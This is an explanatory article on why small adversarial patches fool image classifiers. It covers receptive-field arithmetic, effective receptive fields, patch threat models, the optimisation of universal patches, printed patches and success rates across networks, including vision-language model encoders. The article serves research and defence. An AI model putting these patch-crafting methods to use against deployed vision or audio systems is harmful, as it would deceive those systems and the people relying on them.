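# Why large receptive fields let small adversarial patches fool neural networks, from image classifiers to audio models

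## What are a receptive field and an adversarial patch?

An adversarial patch is a small contiguous region of an image whose content an attacker chooses freely to make a neural network err. A patch that covers a few per cent of a photograph and leaves the main object in plain view can still make the network report something that is not there. The receptive field of a unit in a network is the part of the input that can affect that unit. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), a paper on defending image classifiers, attributes the success of patches against convolutional classifiers partly to receptive fields so wide that a small patch lies inside most of them.

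### How a convolutional classifier reaches its answer

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network processes this grid in layers. Each layer has kernels, small windows of learned weights that are often three pixels wide and three high. The layer slides each kernel across the grid, and at every position it multiplies the values under the kernel by the same weights and adds up the products. With many kernels, the layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, at each position. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting grid of vectors, called a feature map, is the input to the next layer.

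The vector at one position of a feature map is called a local feature. The stride is the distance in the input between the centres of two adjacent units' receptive fields. A single layer with a stride of 2 moves its kernel two positions at a time, which halves the width of the map, and the strides of successive layers multiply. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, is used throughout the literature on patches. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives its total stride as 32. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore becomes a map of 7 by 7 positions, or 49 local features.

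The classifier must turn these vectors into one score for each class. It first averages all of them into a single vector, a step known as global average pooling, and then takes a weighted sum of that vector's entries. With local features u₁ to uₙ, a vector w of learned weights for the class and a learned constant b, the score is

score = w · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n + b

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Averaging and weighting are both linear, so they can change places without altering the result:

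score = (w·u₁ + w·u₂ + … + w·uₙ)/n + b

Each term w·uᵢ is the class evidence at one position, which is the amount that one local feature contributes to the score of one class before the division by n. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a classifier based on this exchange. Each of BagNet's local features depends on only a small square of the image, so a map of class evidence shows exactly which squares supported each class. The same sum holds in an ordinary ResNet-50, but its map is much harder to interpret because each local feature may depend on the whole image.

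### The receptive field, layer by layer

Xiang and colleagues define the receptive field of a local feature as the set of pixels for which the feature's gradient is not zero, so changing a pixel outside the field does not change the feature. In a convolutional network, the width of the field depends only on the kernel sizes and strides, not on training or data.

Araujo and colleagues derive the width by working backwards from one unit in the last layer. Suppose that this unit depends on r adjacent positions in some layer's output, and that the layer has a kernel of width k and a stride of s. The r positions have centres s apart in the layer's input, so from the first centre to the last they span s(r − 1) + 1 places. The kernel reaches beyond these centres and adds k − 1 more. The unit thus depends on sr + k − s places one layer further down. Repeating the step down to the image gives

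r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁)

where l runs over the layers from first to last, and the product in brackets is 1 for the first layer.

For a one-dimensional input and two layers with kernels of width 3 and strides of 1, the formula gives a receptive field of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 inputs. Shrinking one kernel to width 1 reduces the field to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 inputs. If both kernels have width 3 but the first layer has a stride of 2, the second layer's term doubles and the field grows to 1 + 2 + 2·2 = 7 inputs. For an image, the calculation applies to height and width separately. A dilated kernel has gaps between its weights, and the formula uses its full span, so a kernel of width k whose weights are spaced d apart counts as having width d(k − 1) + 1.

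Real networks have dozens of such terms, and the later ones include large products of strides. Araujo and colleagues calculated that the receptive field is 195 pixels wide for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. (A ResNet has skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers, so the widths given here are for the widest path.) A field of 483 pixels is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel photograph, and the excess covers the blank padding around the photograph. Across the networks they compared, accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, rose roughly with the logarithm of the field's width. They conjecture that high-level recognition requires a wide field, but note that the networks also differed in depth and other design choices, so the comparison can't confirm this.

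Shrinking a network's receptive field takes little redesign. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the 3-by-3 kernels in ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 kernels to make three versions of BagNet, with receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

### The effective receptive field

The formula gives the outer limit of what can affect a unit. Within that limit, influence is very uneven because some input cells have more paths to the unit than others. A path is a chain of connections from an input cell up through the layers to the unit. In a one-dimensional network with kernels of width 3 and strides of 1, the middle cell has several paths, while each outermost cell has only one, which must step inwards at every layer.

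| Layers | Paths from each input cell to the output unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4, 1 |

Xiang and colleagues use the two- and three-layer cases to show that the gap between the number of paths to the output from the central cell and from an edge cell widens very quickly with depth. With two layers, the central cell has three times as many paths as the edge cell, and with four layers it has nineteen times as many. If all the weights equal one and the network has no nonlinear step, raising a cell's value by one raises the output by the number of paths from that cell.

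In a network with learned weights, this amount has to be measured. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the partial derivative ∂y/∂x, the rate at which a central output unit y responds to a small change in an input pixel x. They set the gradient to 1 at y and 0 at its neighbours, then ran backpropagation, the standard procedure for training, down to the image, which gives the derivative for all pixels at once. Since the derivative varies from picture to picture, they averaged it over many inputs. The effective receptive field is the region where the influence is more than negligible.

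Its shape follows from the path counts. Luo and colleagues observed that, once the kernel weights add up to one, the influence of a cell equals the probability that a random walk ends there, with one independent step per layer. By the central limit theorem the sum of many independent steps is approximately Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. For L layers with uniform kernels of width k, its standard deviation is

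σ = √(L(k² − 1)/12)

while the receptive field has width L(k − 1) + 1. With ten layers of width 3, σ is about 2.6 cells and the field is 21 cells wide. With forty layers σ has doubled to about 5.2, and the field has nearly quadrupled to 81. The effective field grows with the square root of depth and the receptive field in proportion to depth, so in a deeper network the appreciable influence takes up a smaller share of the region that could have any.

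The derivation needs strong assumptions. It starts from a network without nonlinear steps and treats every layer as having the same weights, or at least random weights of the same variance. To include the ReLU, Luo and colleagues assumed that its on-off pattern is independent of the weights, which need not be true after training. The theory still predicted their measurements on untrained networks fairly well. The effective receptive field grew as depth to the power 0.56, compared with a predicted 0.5.

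Training can enlarge the effective receptive field, though it stays concentrated at the centre. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label street scenes pixel by pixel. Its units had a receptive field 505 pixels wide, but their effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 afterwards. Strides and dilation also enlarge the effective field, and skip connections make it smaller.

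Later measurements on trained classifiers agree. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, measured an effective radius of 71 pixels in ResNet-50, whose receptive field has a half-width of about 241 pixels. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) instead measured the smallest central rectangle that holds half of all the influence on a unit, using photographs enlarged to 1,024 pixels a side. This rectangle covered 3.2% of the image for ResNet-101, 3.9% for ResNet-152, which has 51 more layers, and 43.2% for a network with kernels up to 31 wide. This is consistent with the effective field growing in proportion to kernel width but only with the square root of depth. Figures from different papers can't be compared directly, because each paper sets its own threshold for appreciable influence, but they all show that a ResNet's effective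 field is far smaller than its receptive field. Any argument that wide receptive fields make patches powerful must account for this.

### The patch as a threat model

A threat model states what an attacker may change and what counts as success. For patches it fits in one line:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the attacked image, and z is the attacker's content. The mask m is a grid with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies grids pixel by pixel. The attack replaces the pixels inside the patch with z, which can take any valid pixel values, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Xiang and colleagues let the attacker put the patch anywhere, even on top of the main object, and limit only its size. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the class the attacker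 chose.

Later papers still use this formula but differ in what they assume the defender knows. *CertMask* (2025) keeps the mask, lets the attacker put any content inside it, and assumes that the defender knows the patch's dimensions. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) gives the attacker the same freedom but assumes only that the patch is much smaller than the image.

An attacker can compute z for a single photograph or look for a universal patch, which works on many inputs without being recomputed. In Yu et al.'s formulation, the attacker finds a universal patch by maximising the average log-probability of the target class over many images and patch placements.

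Most earlier research on adversarial examples dealt with faint noise over the whole image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote the altered image as x′ = x + η, where x is the original image and no entry of the noise η exceeds a small ε in size. Their fast gradient sign method changes each pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. On ImageNet they used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record and is invisible to a person. They explained that these small changes add up across inputs. If a unit takes a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size m, well-chosen noise can shift the sum by εmn, which grows with n however small ε is.

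An adversarial patch is visible and covers only a small part of the image, but it can change the pixels there to any value. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels, equivalent to a square about 39 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of one 8-bit step changes each value by 1/255, while a patch can change the values under it by as much as 1. Added up over the image, the patch can therefore make more than seven times as much change as the noise, all of it in one place. A patch is also far easier to use outside a computer, because an attacker can print it and stick it to an object, whereas noise would require control over every pixel the camera records.

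The size of the change also matters for the effective receptive field, because a gradient describes the response to a tiny change in a pixel, but a patch replaces pixels outright. To account for this, Yu and colleagues gradually blend the clean image into the patched one and average the gradient along the way. Multiplying that average by the difference between the two images gives the exact change in a local feature. They then approximate the average with the ordinary effective receptive field, an approximation they checked by experiment on ResNet-50.

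### Attention and spectrograms

Transformers combine positions by attention instead of convolution. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and represents each as a vector. In an attention layer, the output at position i is a weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed from position j and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to one. The layer computes the weights by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from every position j, exponentiating each result and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The weights therefore depend on the image, whereas a convolution applies the same kernel to every image. Each unit's receptive field is the entire input from the first layer on, unless the designer restricts attention to local windows, as in the Swin transformer. The effective field can still be narrower. *VisionHOPE* (2026)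 shows gradient maps, averaged over 50,000 photographs, in which a small vision transformer responds most strongly near the centre, at least at the output of its second block.

A spectrogram represents sound as a grid, much like an image. Software cuts a recording into short, usually overlapping slices of time, called frames, and computes how much energy each frame has at each frequency. Speech systems commonly start a new frame every 10 milliseconds, so half a second of sound fills about 50 frames and a ten-second recording about 1,000. Convolution and attention work on this grid much as they do on an image, and the receptive-field formula then gives a width in frames. The audio counterpart of a patch is an adversarial segment, a short sound that an attacker adds to a recording. Sounds mix in air, so the segment is added to any speech already there instead of replacing it. The attacked recording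 is x′ = x + δ, where x is the original recording and δ is the added sound, which is zero outside the segment.

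## What did the first adversarial patches show, and how were they explained?

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) described a universal patch for image classifiers, a sticker meant to make a classifier output whatever class the attacker chose. The attacker could print it without knowing the scene. Other researchers had already fooled face recognition with patterned spectacle frames and traffic-sign classifiers with stickers on stop signs, but they had designed each attack for one face or one kind of object. A month after *Adversarial Patch*, *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reported a similar attack with a much smaller patch. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, credits Brown and colleagues with introducing the adversarial patch.

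### One patch for any scene

Brown and colleagues made the patch by training its pixels while keeping the network's weights fixed. At each step they pasted the patch onto a random photograph at a random position, size and angle. They then computed how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the log-probability of the target class, and adjusted the pixels to raise it. Over many steps this maximises the average log-probability across these random choices. Since the background keeps changing, the pattern can't depend on the details of any one photograph.

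The researchers chose "toaster" as the target class and attacked five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained some patches on a single network and tested them on the same one. They trained another on all five networks together and averaged its success across them. To imitate an attacker without access to the target network, they also trained patches on four networks and tested them on the fifth. They used an ordinary picture of a toaster as the control. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions on 400 test images.

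Brown and colleagues published the success rates only as a plot. According to Karmon and colleagues, a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases when the attacker had access to the network. The ordinary picture of a toaster did much worse, so adding a small toaster to the scene doesn't fully explain the effect. Brown and colleagues acknowledged in a workshop version of the paper that the trained patch can still look something like its target. They also disguised patches with a tie-dye pattern and the outline of a peace sign, but these had to cover about 35% of the image for a similar success rate.

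*Tutorial 10* of the UvA DLC Notebooks, teaching material for a deep learning course, gives exact figures for a simpler version of the experiment. It uses one network, ResNet-34, and places each patch at random positions during training, without rotating or rescaling it. The table gives the share of images that the network assigned to the target class.

| Target class | 32-pixel patch (2% of the image) | 48-pixel patch (5%) | 64-pixel patch (8%) |
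|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 48.9% | 90.5% | 98.6% |
| Goldfish | 69.5% | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| School bus | 78.8% | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| Lipstick | 43.4% | 86.1% | 96.4% |
| Pineapple | 79.7% | 94.5% | 98.7% |

The choice of class matters a great deal for the smallest patch but hardly at all for the largest. Patches also fool networks they weren't trained on, though less reliably. The 64-pixel pineapple patch fooled DenseNet-121, which has a different design, on 65% of images without further training.

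For a physical test, Brown and colleagues printed a patch on a standard colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana. VGG16, one of the five networks they had used to train the patch, classified the scene as a banana with 97% confidence before the patch was added and as a toaster with 99% confidence afterwards. The patch also had some effect on Demitasse, a phone app whose network they hadn't trained on, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The printed patch was a demonstration, and they gave no success rate for it.

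### A smaller patch away from the object

Karmon and colleagues wanted to find blind spots in the Inception v3 classifier, not make a printable sticker. They restricted the patch to 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, or 2% of the area, and placed it near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the main object. At each training step, they changed the patch to raise the target class's score and lower the score of whichever class currently scored highest.

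They ran the attack in two versions. In one, the patch could contain only valid pixel values. In the other, it could contain any numbers, which they compared to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. An attacker who supplies an ordinary image file can use only the first version.

They first fit each patch to one photograph and one position, with no limits on its values. The network predicted the target class in 91% of trials and stopped predicting the original class in 98%. But moving a patch by a single pixel brought back the original class, and the patch failed on other photographs unless a border of the original image was copied with it.

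Universal patches had to work in different photographs and positions, so Karmon and colleagues trained them at random positions in 100 photographs. They made patches for 14 target classes and tested each in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs.

| Result on new photographs | Any values allowed | Valid pixel values only |
|---|---|---|
| Target class has at least 90% probability | 43% | 28.3% |
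| Target class has the highest probability | 89% | 74.1% |
| Network no longer outputs the original class | 100% | 78.9% |

Position mattered little for the unrestricted patches. When the researchers moved them across the test images, the target class reached 90% probability at 83% of positions on average.

Patches worked much better for some target classes than for others. With valid pixel values, a baseball patch gave "baseball" an average probability of 0.98 on photographs of bananas, while a volcano patch gave "volcano" only 0.06. Karmon and colleagues conjectured that a small patch can imitate a class with a distinctive local structure more easily than one that depends on overall shape. The original class also mattered, and nearly every patch did poorly on photographs of academic gowns.

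### The salience explanation

Brown and colleagues attributed their result to how classifiers are trained. A photograph may show several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network must learn to pick out the most salient item. They believed the patch exploits this by being "much more salient than objects in the real world". On this view, the banana on the table still supports the class "banana", but the patch supports "toaster" more strongly. The weak performance of the ordinary toaster picture fits this explanation, but they didn't measure salience separately, so it remained a hypothesis.

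An object detector can report several objects, and a segmentation network labels every pixel, so neither has to choose a single label for the whole image. Brown and colleagues therefore expected such a network to label the patch as a toaster and leave the rest of the image unaffected, but they didn't test this. Wide receptive fields are a reason to doubt that the rest would be unaffected, because they let a patch affect units centred on other parts of the image.

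Karmon and colleagues tested the claim about salience. They took patched images that the network misclassified and used gradients to adjust all the pixels, step by step, until the network predicted the original class again. In a second version, they pushed the image away from the target class instead. They then added up how much each pixel had changed. If the patch dominated the network's response, its pixels should have changed the most.

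The changes usually fell outside the patch. In one photograph, a patch made the network classify a sports car as an "iPod" with 98% probability, but the changes fell on the front of the car and its surroundings, with almost none on the patch. To measure this across 2,800 patched images, the researchers ranked 42-pixel squares by the changes inside them. When they ranked squares by their largest single change, the top square overlapped the patch in less than 1% of cases. When they ranked them by total change, it overlapped in under 0.2% of cases for unrestricted patches and just over 5% for patches with valid pixel values. For comparison, a square placed uniformly at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time.

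The experiment is good evidence that the patch often isn't the most sensitive part of the image, but it doesn't show that the patch contributes little to the wrong answer. A gradient measures how strongly the score would respond if a region changed further, which can differ from how much that region has already contributed. Suppose a score equals a + 2b, where the patch sets a to 100 and the rest of the image sets b to 1. The patch supplies 100 of the 102 points, yet the score responds twice as strongly to a small change in b as to the same change in a.

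Other researchers have reached different conclusions about where a patch shows up. Hayes (2018) built a defence that locates the patch, based on the intuition that it dominates the pixels' influence on the output, but also presented a simple attack that breaks the defence. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, used Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to map which regions support a class. They tested patches designed to blend into the picture, and in about 70% of cases the map's highest point lay outside the patch, so a patch can evidently succeed without being the most prominent region on such a map. Their patches covered 14% of the image, so a random point would lie outside 86% of the time. The peak therefore landed on the patch more often than chance, but this may be because they deliberately placed the patches in regions that mattered to the original class.

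The UvA DLC Notebooks tutorial suggests a more mechanical explanation. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so a patch that drives one unit to a very high value could overpower many other features. This would explain how a small region can outweigh a large object, but the tutorial doesn't test the idea.

### What the experiments leave undecided

Neither Brown and colleagues nor Karmon and colleagues mention receptive fields, and their experiments couldn't have isolated the effect of receptive field width because they didn't vary it while holding the rest of the network constant. Brown and colleagues tested five networks that differ in depth and many other respects, and their main comparison averages over all five. Karmon and colleagues used a single network and left to future research whether some architectures are easier to fool than others.

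More than one mechanism could explain a high success rate. ResNet-50, for example, averages class evidence over 49 positions. A patch could raise the average for "toaster" by 10 by adding 10 at every position, which requires receptive fields wide enough for all 49 local features to respond to it. It could also add 490 at one position and nothing elsewhere, which requires only that one local feature can take an extreme value. The salience explanation is about how strongly the patch supports its class, while the receptive-field explanation is about how many positions the patch can affect, so both could be true.

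### How well patches work on recent models

An attacker with full access to the network can still succeed almost every time. Dutta and Zhang reran both original methods with "toaster" as the target and a patch covering 14% of the image. Brown and colleagues' method succeeded on 99.1% of images for ResNet-50, 100% for VGG16, and 99.8% and 97.9% for two sizes of Swin transformer. Karmon and colleagues' method succeeded on between 93.6% and 100% of images for the same four networks. These patches covered seven times as much of the image as the 2% patches of 2018, so the results show that the newer networks are vulnerable but not how small a patch would suffice.

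Ready-made patches are much less reliable. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested ten classifiers against patches from *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark dataset. These patches were trained on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, so the results for the other seven networks show how well the patches transfer. The table shows six of the ten classifiers.

| Network | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Output is the attacker's target |
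|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (used in training) | 66.6% | 10.5% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-18 (used in training) | 76.1% | 29.8% | 46.1% |
| VGG16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 85.1% | 82.7% | 0.7% |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 85.7% | 83.7% | 0.7% |

A patch can cause many errors on an unfamiliar network without producing the class that the attacker wanted. The patches barely affected the two transformers, but this doesn't show that transformers resist patches in general, since all three networks used to train the patches were convolutional, and Dutta and Zhang fooled Swin-Tiny almost every time with patches made for it. Kumar and Agarwal found that adding noise to the images made the transferred patches more effective, raising the targeted success rate to as much as 30.3% on ResNet-50 and 10.8% on Swin-Tiny.

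Some patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. *Vision Transformers* (2025) measured how often realistic-looking patches stopped a classifier from recognising a person. The patches succeeded on 66% of images for one vision transformer and 40% for a version pre-trained on a larger dataset.

Position can also decide whether a patch works. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report that their 32-pixel patches fooled ResNet-50 on 97.8% of images when placed at the peak of a Grad-CAM map, but on only 5.0% when placed at random. Their figures need some caution because the random-placement results for this patch size are identical to two decimal places for two transformers, which suggests a copying error.

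Vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, inherit the problem from the image encoders they are built on. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested a universal physical patch on infrared pictures of people. In the examples shown, an encoder from CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text, recognised the unpatched people with over 96% confidence but classified most of the patched ones as zebras, giraffes or elephants, and one as a frisbee. The patch also degraded the language output of models that use such encoders. BLIP-2's score on one set of tests fell from 70.2 to 51.8.

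## How does a large receptive field extend a small patch's reach?

How many positions a patch can affect is the question that Xiang and colleagues took up in *PatchGuard*, which they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021. They blamed two properties of ordinary classifiers: wide receptive fields, and a plain average over local features that lets a few abnormally large ones dominate. Their argument about wide fields has four steps:

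1. A local feature depends only on the pixels in its receptive field, so a patch can change only the features whose fields it touches.
2. ResNet-50's fields are 483 pixels wide, so even a small patch touches the fields of most features.
3. A patch that lies in a feature's field can change which class that feature supports.
4. The classifier averages over all positions, so when enough of them support wrong classes, the final prediction is likely to be wrong too.

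A feature's receptive field is, by definition, the part of the input that can influence it, and anyone can check the claim about ResNet-50 with arithmetic. Whether a patch that overlaps the field will change the feature depends on the trained network, so that needs an experiment. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a later paper on object detectors, makes the stronger claim that a small patch can corrupt most of the features if the receptive field is too large.

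### Counting the positions within reach

Consider one row of pixels. The patch is p pixels wide and starts at pixel a, so it ends at pixel a + p − 1. A receptive field of width r that starts at pixel e ends at e + r − 1. The two overlap if the field starts no later than the patch ends and ends no earlier than the patch starts. This means that e must lie between a − r + 1 and a + p − 1, a run of p + r − 1 pixels. Fields start every s pixels, where s is the stride, so the number of fields that the patch touches is at most

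w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a square image the same limit holds for rows and columns, so a square patch can reach at most w by w positions of the feature map.

Xiang and colleagues derive the formula from the opposite direction, starting with the widest patch that can touch n fields but never n + 1. They find that its width is ns − r + 1 and solve for n. In their illustration, the fields are 3 pixels wide and the stride is 4, which leaves a one-pixel gap between neighbouring fields. A patch 2 pixels wide can touch only one field, while a patch 3 pixels wide can span the gap and touch two.

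For a 39-pixel patch (3% of the image) on BagNet-17, which has 17-pixel receptive fields and a stride of 8, the formula gives 55/8, which rounds up to 7. The table shows the results for all three BagNets and ResNet-50.

| Network | Field width | Stride | Positions in the map | Positions within reach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 8 | 27 × 27 | 6 × 6 | 4.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 8 | 26 × 26 | 7 × 7 | 7.2% |
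| BagNet-33 | 33 | 8 | 24 × 24 | 9 × 9 | 14.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 32 | 7 × 7 | 7 × 7 | 100% |

For ResNet-50 the formula allows 17 positions per side, but the map has only 7. The fields' locations confirm that the patch reaches them all. According to *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the first field starts 239 pixels to the left of the image, and each subsequent field starts 32 pixels further right. The leftmost field runs from pixel −239 to pixel 243, and the rightmost from −47 to 435. The image occupies pixels 0 to 223, so every field contains the whole image, including the patch.

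The patch can reach 49 positions in both BagNet-17 and ResNet-50. Those are all the positions ResNet-50 has, but BagNet-17 averages them with 627 others that the patch can't reach. The share of positions the patch can reach depends mainly on how p + r compares with the width of the image. The stride matters much less, because a larger stride reduces both the number of positions within reach and the total number.

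Reach can't explain why a large patch fools ResNet-50 more often than a small one, because a single altered pixel already reaches all 49 positions. In BagNet-17, a single pixel can reach at most 9 of the 676 positions, so a larger patch reaches more of them.

### How many local predictions a patch changes

Xiang and colleagues tested the argument by attacking ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and the validation images of ImageNette (ten of ImageNet's easier classes) and CIFAR-10 (very small pictures in ten classes). For each image, they picked five random locations, adjusted the patch at each one over 500 gradient steps to increase the network's error, and kept the best of the five results. The attacks were untargeted, and each patch was made for a single image.

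They then looked at the local prediction at each position, which is the class with the most evidence there. The table gives their results. It also includes a row, calculated from those results, for the net loss as a share of the local predictions that were correct before the attack.

| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean image | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
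| Wrong local predictions, attacked image | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Increase in percentage points | 24.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Net loss of correct local predictions | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Wrong final predictions, attacked image | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

Most local predictions on ImageNet were wrong even without a patch. Training only requires the average to favour the right class, and with 1,000 classes, the prediction at a single position often favours another one. The increase in wrong predictions looks smallest on ImageNet because fewer local predictions were correct to begin with. On all three datasets, the increase equalled between half and three-fifths of the local predictions that were correct without the patch.

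The patch reached every position but changed the local prediction at only some of them. On a map of 49 positions, it caused about 12 more wrong local predictions on ImageNet and 20 more on ImageNette. In a footnote, Xiang and colleagues attribute this gap to the weak influence of pixels far from a receptive field's centre.

Yu and colleagues measured an effective radius of 71 pixels for ResNet-50, which allows a rough check of that explanation. If the patch is in the middle of the image, 16 of the 49 units have centres within 71 pixels of the patch's centre, and if it is in a corner, fewer than ten do. These counts are of the same order as the 12 and 20 extra errors, and far below 49. The comparison is loose because the effective radius depends on a chosen threshold, and because the number of changed local predictions understates how many features the patch disturbed. A patch could push a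 feature a long way towards a wrong class without making that class the top prediction.

On ImageNette, an attack made 99.1% of final predictions wrong, yet nearly 44% of local predictions were still correct. So the patch doesn't need to change the prediction at every position it reaches, and the final prediction must depend on the size of the class evidence as well as the number of positions.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the changes in local predictions stem mainly from the large receptive field. Their case study supports this only indirectly, since it doesn't test the same attack on a network with narrower fields. A small patch changed local predictions across much of the map, which would be impossible with very narrow fields, but the study can't show how much of the attack's success depends on this wide reach.

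### Equal reach, unequal success

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) tested whether a patch's size and position affect how often it fools ResNet-50. If reach alone decided the outcome, neither would make a difference. They pasted ready-made patches from the *ImageNet-Patch* dataset onto ImageNet photographs at every second pixel, across and down. An attack counted as a success if it changed the prediction for a photograph that ResNet-50 had classified correctly.

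A 50-pixel-wide patch designed to look like a plate to the network succeeded on 39% of photographs when placed at random. Shrinking the patch to 25 pixels lowered its success rate to 19%. The 50-pixel patch worked in at least one position on 84% of photographs, and using a separate network that outlines objects to choose the position raised its success rate from 39% to 46%.

Factors other than the strength of the attack could also explain these figures. Shrinking a patch changes its pattern as well as its area, and a patch that covers the object hides information that the classifier needs. With thousands of positions to try, some will change the network's answer on a photograph that it only just classified correctly. Even a 10-pixel patch, which covers 0.2% of the image, worked in at least one position on 69% of photographs. But reach did not cause the differences, because all these patches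 lay within all 49 receptive fields.

Kazoom and colleagues found an even larger effect of size with patches they generated for the attack. On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, apparently the ResNet-50 from their other experiments, 8-pixel patches succeeded 19.3% of the time and 32-pixel patches 97.8%.

Training can also change how often a patch fools a network without changing the patch's reach. Kimhi and colleagues repeated their test on a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, which has the same kernels and strides as the ordinary version and therefore the same receptive fields. The 25-pixel plate patch, placed at random, fooled it on 11% of photographs, compared with 19% for the ordinary version. The difference was much smaller for the 50-pixel patch, 36% compared with 39%.

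Xiang and Mittal point out in *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the leading undefended classifiers all have large receptive fields. Among these networks, receptive field size is a poor predictor of which will best resist a patch.

### Is a unit with a wide field easier to steer?

A patch's reach is how many units it touches. A wider receptive field also gives each unit more inputs for an attacker to use, but this doesn't necessarily make the unit easier to push. In the εmn formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, the shift that noise of size ε can cause grows in proportion to the number of inputs n only if the average weight m stays the same as inputs are added.

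*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this assumption. Networks usually start training with random weights whose variance is proportional to 1/n, which keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. The typical weight then shrinks as 1/√n, so the shift grows as ε√n instead of εn. The paper proved that at the start of training, vulnerability to faint noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs in almost all common architectures. In its experiments, this growth persisted after training unless a strong enough penalty on steep gradients was applied. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also reports that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of inputs rises, but leaves open whether the cause is the architecture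 or how data fill a high-dimensional space.

Both results concern an attacker who can change every input. A patch controls only some of them, which reverses the effect of width once the field is larger than the patch. A single linear unit shows why. Suppose that it has n independent inputs, each with a variance of 1, and that every weight equals 1/√n, so that its output also has a variance of 1. A patch covers k of the inputs and raises each by c. The output then rises by

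k · c · (1/√n) = ck/√n

If the patch covers the whole field, k equals n and the shift is c√n, consistent with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' result. If the patch covers only part of the field, widening the field increases n but not k, so the shift gets smaller.

A 39-by-39-pixel patch can completely cover a 17-by-17 field. With one input per pixel, both n and k are 289, and the shift is 289c/17 = 17c. In a 483-by-483 field, the patch covers 39 × 39 = 1,521 inputs, and the shift is 1,521c/483, or about 3.1c. Much of that field is blank padding, and counting only the 224-by-224 real pixels gives about 6.8c. Either way, the patch shifts the wide unit less than half as much as the narrow one.

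However, the shift grows with the field's width until the field is as wide as the patch, rising from 9c in BagNet-9 to 33c in BagNet-33 and peaking at 39c when the widths match. It then falls in inverse proportion to the field's width. In this illustration, widening the field beyond the patch lets the attacker affect more units but shift each one less.

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested part of this reasoning on a real ResNet-50. They let the attack change only a random subset of the 150,528 input values in a 224×224 colour image, each by at most ε. When they plotted the success rate against ε times the share of values the attack could change, the curves for different subset sizes were almost the same. The linear unit predicts this, because ck/√n is proportional to c times k/n when n is fixed. Success dropped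 markedly only when the share fell below about 10%.

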